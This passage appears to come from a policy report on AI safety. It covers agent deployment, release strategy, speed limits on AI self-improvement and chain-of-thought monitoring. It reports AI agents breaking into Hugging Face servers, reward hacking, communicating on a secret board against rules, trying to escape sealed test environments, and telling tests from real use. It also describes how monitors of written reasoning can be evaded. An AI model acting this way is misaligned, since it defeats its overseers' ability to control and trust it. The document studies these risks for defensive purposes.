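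Nobody has repeated the incident with a weaker model, but the mix of models involved gives some clues about what would have happened. METR attributes about 95 percent of the agents involved to an unreleased research model and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI describes the two as similar in scale. The test included other models, and METR found no sign that many of their agents took part, though it did not report their number or capability.

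A weaker model would probably have tried to cheat. OpenAI calls the general behaviour reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way to get a higher score, and simple AI systems were doing it a decade ago. A weaker model might also have used the exposed passwords. But breaking into the servers required finding previously unknown flaws, which a weaker model would have been less likely to do. Using many agents can make up for some lack of skill, since METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached even with much more time. The incident therefore required both a capable model and loose permissions, and OpenAI could have changed the permissions without waiting for a different model.

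Loose permissions also slowed OpenAI down. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and reported significant costs and delays to its research. Tighter permissions would have had drawbacks too, but they might have saved time overall.

### How agents work together

The Hugging Face agents became dangerous partly because they organised themselves. Three other studies from 2026 kept the model fixed and varied how its copies worked together.

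In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a nine-agent team of one manager and eight programmers. They used five of Anthropic's models and ran most set-ups about 30 times. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents' targets were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

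The agents could not meet both targets. The final test had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Treating 27 and discharging 73 costs an average of $1,445 per patient, which exceeds the cost target. The agents had to choose which target to miss, and teams were more likely than single agents to leave cases untreated. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

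The order changed on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from how one copy behaves alone.

On the sepsis task, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams across the five models. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix problems they found. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank to about 4 points. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the AI system that labelled these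 behaviours knew how each run had ended, although it had to support its labels with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours explained less of the gap.

Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. On the sepsis task, this raised teams' safety scores to about the level of a single agent or higher. Teams had spent less on treatment when their safety scores were lower, so restoring safety meant spending more. But the remedy required no new training and would not delay the next model.

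The agents in that study shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each agent a different user, with requests that competed for something scarce. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios and compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could send each other messages:

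| What the users shared | Measure | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for changes to software | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients seen on time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the teams did.

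As groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents often shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent, while Opus 5 never did. Among the personal assistants, the agent that placed the order was nearly always sent a message about the special request, but often had not read it before ordering.

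Opus 5 agents at the clinic did better without direct messages, relying on shared patient notes, so more communication does not always help. Simple, specific fixes worked well. Clearer booking instructions raised the clinic teams' scores from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's. Stopping the assistants from checking out with unread messages turned 73 percent of Opus 5's failed attempts into successes, compared with 46 percent when the researchers only reran them.

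*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an effect from an even smaller change. Groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. With the model Sol, they completed an average of 5.12 jobs when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different number. Across the whole experiment, both cases used the same set of instructions, distributed differently. With another model, Haiku, the change had no effect on the agents' choices.

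Most of these failures involved too little cooperation. Agents in the sepsis teams, for example, kept to their own part of the work and overlooked the patients. The Hugging Face agents instead cooperated far too well, abandoning their own tasks to help the group, and PHASEONE[big] gave them the kind of leadership that the sepsis teams lacked. A strong coordinator makes a group more effective at whatever it is trying to do, so appointing one improves safety only if the coordinator has the right aim and answers to someone.

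### Systems that do not pursue goals

These measures all manage agents that already exist. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes that developers build a "Scientist AI" instead. The paper divides agency into intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and the pursuit of goals. A Scientist AI would keep the intelligence and have as little as possible of the other two.

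The system would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain what people have observed, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would use probabilities, so if two theories fitted the evidence equally well, the system would give weight to both. A system that has no preference about what happens after it answers would have no reason to deceive its users or resist being switched off.

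Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. An agent that runs for a long time would need a very strict threshold. If an agent takes 10,000 independent actions and each has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

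One objection is that a question-answering system is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could write a short program that asks it which action would best achieve some goal, carries out that action, and asks again. The design therefore protects against a system that develops its own goals but not against a user who supplies them, so access to the system and its weights would still matter.

Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that this combination poses the greatest danger. A program that predicts protein shapes is extremely good at its job, but it is narrow and takes no actions. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre thinks people can have most of what they want from AI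 with systems that lack at least one of the three properties, and he would place the heaviest legal liability on systems that have them all.

His proposal combines a development choice with limits on the computing power that developers may use, and those limits would slow the frontier directly. But avoiding the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence doesn't depend on those limits. Today's frontier models are already general and increasingly intelligent, so autonomy is the only one of the three that developers could still restrict without making their models worse at answering questions.

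### Whether agents will replace tools

The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such restraint would not last. A tool AI gives information or advice and leaves the action to a person, as a map program suggests a route but leaves the driving to the driver. Gwern thinks agents will beat tools partly because they are more useful, since a system that has to wait for a person is slower and more expensive. He also thinks they will become more intelligent, because learning and thinking involve choices, such as which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem. A system that learns to make these choices well will improve faster than one that only receives what people give it.

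Software development supports the first reason. Anthropic found that the share of projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Outside software, agents "barely exist", according to a headline in The Decoder from early 2026. A programmer can test an agent's code within minutes and undo a bad change, but a lawyer can't test or take back a letter that an agent has sent. Agents have displaced tools first where mistakes are easy to spot and undo, which is also where autonomy is least dangerous.

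How much human approval slows an agent depends heavily on how often the agent needs it. Suppose a task takes 40 actions of 45 seconds each, or 30 minutes, and each approval takes two minutes. If a person has to approve every action, the task takes 110 minutes. If only two risky actions need approval, as at level 4, it takes 34 minutes. A company that required approval for every action would probably lose to one that didn't, but requiring it only for the risky actions adds just 13 percent to the task's time.

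The delay from human approvals is small, but it will take up a larger share of the task's time as agents become faster. If each action took one second, the task would take 40 seconds without approvals and 4 minutes 40 seconds with two, seven times as long. Competition would then push developers to weaken even the most sensible approval rule. They could respond by letting an automated guard handle ordinary cases and asking people to approve only the few actions that are hard to undo.

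Gwern's second reason is a more serious problem for Scientist AI. Reasoning models improved greatly after developers began rewarding them for choosing their own steps towards a correct answer, which is roughly what he predicted. The same kind of training can produce the behaviour that worries Bengio. In a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that agents increasingly tried to find hidden files and grading code, and increasingly communicated with each other when this was forbidden. Training had rewarded some of this cheating.

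A non-agentic system could provide some of the same benefits without pursuing goals. If a scientist asks which of ten experiments would be most informative, a system that only estimates probabilities can answer, and the scientist can run the experiment. This works when experiments take weeks, but it works badly when each experiment is a line of reasoning that a model can try and discard in a second, because no person can choose that quickly.

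If Gwern is right about this, limiting what an agent may do is still independent of overall speed, but refusing to build agents is not, because a world without them would reach the same capabilities later. A Scientist AI could be useful without outcompeting agents, since companies that run agents would have a reason to buy a guardrail for them. But it would have to understand the agents' plans well enough to judge them, which becomes harder if agents learn faster than it does.

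## Deployment surface

People can limit where an agent works as well as what it may do without approval. A system's deployment surface is the set of places, tools and users to which its operator connects it. Describing it requires knowing who can give the system instructions, which tools and data it can reach, which sector it works in, and whether the public uses it or only its developer. A public chatbot may have a hundred million users and no tools, while a research agent inside an AI company may have a few hundred users and broad access to the company's computers.

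### The same agent in two networks

Suppose an agent that keeps software up to date is allowed to install updates and restart any machine on its network without asking, but needs a person's approval to delete anything. A contractor first runs it on a test network of 50 machines that hold copies of real software and have no users. One night the agent installs a faulty update and restarts all 50 machines, which fail to start again. An engineer restores them from a backup the next morning.

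The contractor then installs the same agent, with the same permissions, at a power company, where some machines on the network control circuit breakers in substations. When the agent makes the same mistake there, the operators can't see or switch part of the grid, and if a line then fails, they can't route power around it. The agent has as much autonomy as it had in the test network, but its mistakes can now disrupt the electricity supply.

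The power company could reduce the agent's autonomy by requiring approval for restarts, or reduce the deployment surface by moving the substation machines to a separate network. The second option works even if the agent ignores its instructions, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, provided the networks really are separate.

The danger from losing control of an AI system depends partly on how much damage it could do where it is deployed. It also depends on whether the system could obtain what it would need to keep operating against its overseers' wishes, such as money, passwords, computing power or a copy of its own weights. Deployment at a cloud-computing firm is riskier in this respect than deployment at a power company. Other factors are how quickly people would notice a problem and whether they could undo it.

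The environment also affects how far anyone can trust the tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. Ordinary software rarely behaves differently because someone is testing it. If an agent can tell a test from real use, a faultless month in the test network is weaker evidence of how it will behave at the power company.

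A test network is a small deployment surface only if it has no connection to outside systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. In some of them, models tried to invent false personas online or to slip harmful code into software that anyone can reuse. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that models tried to get out of sealed environments during internal tests.

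Where AI is deployed generally has little effect on the pace of AI development. A developer that keeps its AI out of power grids, hospitals, banks or most other places where people might use it loses some sales, but the next frontier model still arrives at about the same time. The one large exception is AI research itself.

### Gradual release or restriction

A model's deployment surface usually grows most when its developer releases it to the public. People disagree about whether developers should do this early or late.

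OpenAI has long defended early, gradual release, which it calls iterative deployment. Millions of users find faults that a few hundred testers would miss, and schools, employers and governments can get used to a slightly better model before they face a much better one. A company that held back five improvements and released them together would give everyone less chance to adjust. Release does expose some faults. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models in September 2026 after customers complained about the first versions' cost, their data-sharing terms, and a model that refused legitimate requests too readily.

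Paying customers notice and report those faults. A criminal who finds a way around a safeguard will keep quiet about it, and a customer is unlikely to discover that a model misbehaves only when it has access to its developer's research computers. So the case for learning from release is good for everyday defects and much weaker for the worst ones. Release is also a bad way to learn about harms that can't be undone, such as a model helping someone make a dangerous virus.

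By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure that safety and security measures keep up with development. OpenAI took an intermediate approach with Astra, releasing it widely but at first reserving its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers.

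Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Developers face a similar dilemma when they choose how to release a model, because gradual release produces evidence by exposing people to the model, and restricting access to protect them produces less.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, offers a way to use restriction without relying on it forever. The first developer to reach a capability pays a great deal for it, but the cost then falls until many others can afford it, so keeping the capability from spreading would take increasingly intrusive controls. However, there is a period between when people know a capability is coming and when it is widely available. Toner calls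 this an "adaptation buffer" and thinks society should use it to strengthen its defences.

Suppose a company's new model learns in January to find flaws in hospital software, and anyone can download a model with the same skill by July. If the company gives the model to the software's makers in January, they have six months to repair the flaws. If it keeps the discovery secret until a public launch in May, they have two months. If it launches publicly in January, they still have six months before the July model appears, but criminals can use the company's model during that time. Toner's idea is therefore an argument against both secrecy and immediate public release. Its weakness is that the length of the buffer depends on how quickly other developers catch up. Open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in 2026, and some defences, such as replacing old hospital equipment,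 take longer than that.

People also disagreed over who should decide. By June 2026 the US government was involved in delaying some releases. Investors and executives told Axios (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026) that they wanted fixed rules instead of ad hoc decisions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but complained of "a moving target". Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, pointed out that fixed rules need benchmarks, which companies could try to game.

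### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can still use a model that it withholds from the public, which is called internal deployment. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company used it heavily, together with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which it called one of many exploratory versions that it trains in the normal course of research.

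In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argued that AI companies will use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else can, and that hardly any rules govern this. They worried mainly that a company might lose control of a misaligned system it was using in its own research, or might use its private systems to gather enormous power without the public noticing. In other industries, safety rules generally apply before anything is sold. A laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens, for example, has to contain them even if it never sells anything.

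An unreleased model can be more dangerous than a released one because people use it through different channels and it may have access to more sensitive systems. Customers reach a public model through an app or an API, with safeguards in between. Employees may connect an internal model to the company's code, its research computers and the weights of other models, which would be most useful to a misaligned system. Fewer outsiders can examine an internal model, and thieves can steal its weights even if the company never meant to publish it. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on a research model that no customer had used, so withholding that model from release did not prevent the break-in.

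Some people at the leading AI companies now want to keep future models internal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Under one version of the plan, outsiders would get separate products for business, science or mathematics, without access to the full model.

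OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic's responsibility starts in training and covers how it uses its own models, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check their claims about the models. But if they are right, keeping the models internal is a strange remedy. It would prevent misuse by the public, but the sources' main complaint is that researchers can't control the models, and researchers would keep using them. One source expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". A model that can do this is a danger first to the people who work with it. The employees who want to stop training have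 drawn the more consistent conclusion from the same evidence, although their remedy would slow development.

### AI research as a use of AI

The choice of where to use a model affects the overall speed of AI development when the developer uses it to build the next model. Using a model to design experiments, write training code and produce training data makes its successor arrive sooner, while using it to read hospital scans does not. Suppose Worlds A and B have equal capabilities in June 2028, but only World B lets its model work on the computers that train its successor. World B would be ahead by July unless World A's developer found some way to compensate.

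How much AI speeds up research is in dispute. In an assessment commissioned by Anthropic and published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is sceptical, pointing out that Anthropic redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

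Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that research sped up but gives AI less of the credit. Researchers come up with ideas, and computers test them, so each is of limited use without the other. He represents this with an equation in which *L* is research labour, human or artificial, and *C* is the computing power available for research:

progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

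If AI doubles the labour and computing power stays the same, progress is only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Doubling the speed through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers had become more productive would buy more computing power to test their ideas, and that once this is counted, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half. He concludes that rules should restrict computing power for research. But if the company bought the computing power to keep up with its AI researchers, then AI also caused some of that spending, which partly undermines his argument.

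*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) argues that AI does improve AI, but that this won't lead to a sudden runaway. Two announcements from the autumn, reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), fit the first claim. Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap by its Gemini models. Neither announcement shows whether a runaway will follow, since a process can accelerate a great deal and still level off.

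### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei proposes a waiting period as a remedy. He regards recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. One end includes things AI companies have done for years, such as having a model write code that filters data. The other end, which he calls "full RSI", is a model building its successor, which then builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. AI can't do this yet, but he thinks it may soon be able to, and that no company should allow it.

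Under the rule, a company that trains a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which operators insert into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Parekh (2026) explains in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security work during those 14 days.

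Two groups have estimated how much delay the rule would cause if companies followed it from now until the milestone in question:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
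| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | No estimate |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland gave a single figure of about two months for the whole range from 60 to 90 days, and he stresses that all his figures are medians of wide distributions.

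The delays to white-collar automation and superintelligence are longer than a single waiting period, because every new generation of models has to wait again. They are shorter than all the waits added together, because the company continues its research with the previous model. The full automation of AI research comes sooner, and its estimated delay is no longer than one waiting period. Suppose a new model makes research *g* times as fast as the old one did, and the company has to wait *W* days to use it. In that time it does *W* days of research at the old speed, which the new model would have helped it finish in *W*/*g* days. The rule therefore costs it

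*W* × (1 − 1/*g*)

days per generation. With a 60-day wait, a model that makes research 1.1 times as fast costs the company about 5 days, one that makes it 1.5 times as fast costs 20 days, and one that makes it three times as fast costs 40. This is a point in the rule's favour, because it slows research most when models are improving in leaps. Häggström leaves out the research with older models in his own estimate, deliberately giving Amodei the benefit of the doubt. He assumes six more generations until Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and gets 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half of that.

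#### How inspectors would measure it

An inspector would first need to know which models the rule covers. If it applied only to a large jump in capability, a company could make ten small improvements and never trigger the wait. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the rule covers every incremental improvement. The inspector would also need to decide when training has ended, since developers often keep adjusting a model for months. One possible measure of capability is perplexity, which OpenAI has proposed and Amodei has welcomed.

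The next task is to find out what the company used the new model for. Larsen and Dean have designed a logging system for their proposed cap on computing power for capabilities research, and they think it could also verify a waiting period. The company would record every job its computers run. For each internal use of a model, the log would include the model, the amount of text, who made the request, and a link to any research jobs that resulted. AI systems and people would classify each job as capabilities research or not. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. To check a waiting period, the auditor could search the log for models still in that period and follow the links to see whether their use led to capabilities research.

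Larsen and Dean admit that the basic system would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. That may be accurate enough for a cap on computing power but not for a waiting period. A researcher could ask the new model which of ten training methods is the most promising, then start the experiment by hand. The answer might save weeks, but the question would take almost no computing power and the log would not link it to the experiment.

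The exemption for safety work is another gap. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That definition would cover a good deal of alignment research, but a looser one would let a company use its newest model for almost anything it could describe as safety.

#### Objections to the rule

Most of the critics think the rule is too weak. Gould and Bostock point out that it would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Lifland likes waiting periods and thinks even 14 days would be useful practice, but wants a longer one. Häggström objects that Anthropic refuses to adopt the longer wait until its competitors do. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to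 put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to pressure to keep up in the race, and adds that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a post by elifland and romeo, weighs a cap on computing power for AI research against two restrictions on which models may do that research. A lag requires a company to use models that are at least some number of months old, as Amodei's rule does. A freeze bars any model above a set level of capability, however old it is. The post rates caps as similar to lags and freezes or slightly better, and would ideally combine them, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag or freeze has more effect in the long term. In the AI Futures Project's own figures, the cap looks much stronger, with a 15 percent limit causing about a year of delay, but it would also be a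 far greater sacrifice. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that now uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research would have to give up most of that.

A waiting period could also let people test a model before it influences its successor, a benefit that the estimates of delay leave out. If the model has learned to sabotage code or hide information, they might find out before it writes part of the next training run. This benefit would exist even if the rule didn't slow AI development at all. It is doubtful that two weeks is long enough, though. In July 2026, OpenAI took about 11 days to discover what its agents were doing on their secret message board.

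## Monitoring

A waiting period makes a new model safer only if someone uses the time to examine it. What they find depends on what they can observe, which can include the model's written reasoning, its actions, the activity inside its network, and the conduct of the company that built it.

### Four things to watch

Suppose a company asks an agent to make a slow program run faster. The agent deletes the program's error checks, which saves time, and reports that the job is done. The record of its actions contains the deletion, among hundreds of ordinary edits. Its chain of thought may contain a sentence about removing the checks to pass the speed test. The numbers inside the network may form a pattern that researchers associate with deception. To catch the problem, the company still has to run the monitors, read the alerts and act on them.

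| Object of monitoring | Usual watchers | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | A second AI model, which passes suspicious cases to the developer's staff | Reasoning that the model never writes down or that its text misrepresents |
| Actions | Automated filters, security staff, customers who run agents | Intentions, and harmful steps that look ordinary one at a time |
| Internal activity | Researchers and automated detectors with access to the weights | Anything nobody has learned to recognise in the numbers |
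| The developer's conduct | Outside evaluators, auditors, governments | Whatever the developer does not show them |

### Why written reasoning is useful but fragile

Korbak et al.'s *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons why a monitor can learn something from a model's notes. The first, necessity, is that a transformer needs its notes as working memory for long problems, and many of the worst things an AI system could do, such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights to another computer, probably take a lot of planning. The second, propensity, is that models often write down more than they need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

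Monitoring is much better protected when a model needs to write out its reasoning than when it does so only out of habit, because it could lose the habit. Researchers don't know how much of monitoring's success so far is due to need and how much to habit. Monitors have caught models cheating in training and pretending to have goals they lack. They have also exposed faulty tests, such as those where a model had memorised the answers.

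"Chain of Thought Monitorability" calls the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile because ordinary development decisions could destroy it, such as adopting new architectures or using reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Training the written reasoning directly, to make it shorter or less offensive, could also make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Even training only the final answers can affect the written reasoning, since the same weights produce both.

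A chain of thought with no signs of harmful intent is also weak evidence of safety when the model can do the task without writing out its reasoning. As people trust AI with more important work, more of the harmful actions it could take will need no written reasoning. For example, an agent that already controls a company's payments can do serious damage in one step.

The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions about training and release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. The paper does not recommend protecting monitorability regardless of the tradeoffs, because training a model's reasoning directly might make the model much better aligned.

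### How OpenAI measured monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. They are of three kinds:

- **Intervention.** Researchers change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint to an exam question. The monitor has to work out from the chain of thought whether the hint affected the answer.
- **Process.** Experts list every valid way to solve a problem, such as the theorems that could prove a result. The monitor has to identify which one the model used.
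- **Outcome.** Researchers use tasks where they can reliably tell whether the model cheated, and the monitor has to predict this.

The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent of cheating and clears 90 percent of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

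In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Letting the monitor reason for longer also helped, especially when it could read the chain of thought. The main exception was a test of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, where monitorability was very low.

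OpenAI also asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done "something sketchy". This improved detection, but mainly when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the question, which revealed more than its answers. A developer can limit the number of extra queries by using this method only on suspicious cases.

Two large reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability, but OpenAI warned that two runs were little evidence and that much larger ones might have a different effect. Nine months later it reported the substantial decline in Astra, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to newer models. The tests also become less informative as models misbehave less in them, because there is less misbehaviour for a monitor to detect. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

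### The monitorability tax

OpenAI studied the effect of size by training models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same tasks and ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort. At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

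The smaller model needs more computing power to do the same work, and OpenAI calls this extra cost a monitorability tax. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Option | Cost per token | Tokens written | Total cost | Problems solved | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 70% | 0.50 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 70% | 0.70 |
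| Large model, longer reasoning | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 73% | 0.55 |

A developer that switches from the first option to the second gets the same performance and better monitoring but uses twice the compute. With a compute budget of 20,000, though, the developer could also choose the third option. Compared with the third option, the small model's tax is three percentage points of performance. OpenAI uses the term for both the extra compute and the lost performance. Its comparison leaves out waiting time, which could matter more to customers than either. If the large model writes 100 tokens a second and the small one 250, the first option takes 10 seconds and the second takes 40.

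The tax applies when people use a model, so it need not delay the training of the next one. However, it only helps monitoring when a smaller model can do the job. Smaller models can't solve the hardest problems even at full effort, and those are the problems where good monitoring would be most valuable.

The evidence for the tax is fairly thin. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models did not fit the trend. OpenAI also measured ability only on mathematics, science and coding, the same subjects it trained the models on.

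### Whether training improves monitorability

OpenAI had noticed that monitorability rose in the first steps of reinforcement learning, though nobody was training for it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested when this happens. They took two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with about 4 billion and 1.5 billion weights. They trained copies on different kinds of problems for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. These are the average gains across both models, on the same scale from 0 to 1:

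| Training problems | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps. The table exaggerates this slightly, because its first column records the best result at any point in those steps. Problems that required following precise instructions helped most. Adding them as a second stage, after training on the other subjects, also raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 for the larger model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller one.

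Monitorability had only a weak link to capability. Both models generally got better at their tasks during training, but whether this came with higher or lower monitorability depended on the model and the subject. Training on very hard problems gave an average monitorability score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. Allowing longer responses during training reduced the score from 0.36 to 0.29. OpenAI found that longer reasoning helps monitors, but it varied the length of reasoning in a finished model, not during training.

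Xiong and colleagues also found that as monitorability rose, the models' answers drew more on the question and often less on the written reasoning. This is a reason for caution about the scores. Most of the tests change the question, so a model might score well because it is sensitive to the question, even if its reasoning has little influence on its answer. To test this, the team altered the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. The two measures agreed well for the larger model on most tasks, but less consistently for the smaller one.

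The gift therefore depends heavily on the training data, and more capable models do not get it automatically. Bakker and Anwar train for monitorability on purpose. For each question *x*, their method has the model write several chains of thought, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, each followed by an answer. It then rewards a chain of thought *z*ᵢ for making its own answer *o*ᵢ easier to predict than the other chains do. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the answer, the reward is

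log [ *P*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) / average over *k* of *P*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ) ]

Suppose a model writes four chains of thought about one question. The answer it gives after the first chain has a probability of 80 percent given that chain and 20 percent given each of the others. The average is 35 percent, so the reward is log(0.80/0.35), or about 0.83. If all four chains made the answer equally likely, reading the first would not help predict the answer any better than reading the others, and the reward would be log(1), which is zero.

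The method focuses on the least informative chains of thought. It also penalises the model for changing which answers follow from a given chain, which discourages it from giving its words private meanings. The reward does not depend on any monitor's output, so the training does not teach the model to pass a particular monitor.

| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned to cheat on coding tests without mentioning it | Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
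| The same model | Honest work that the monitor wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
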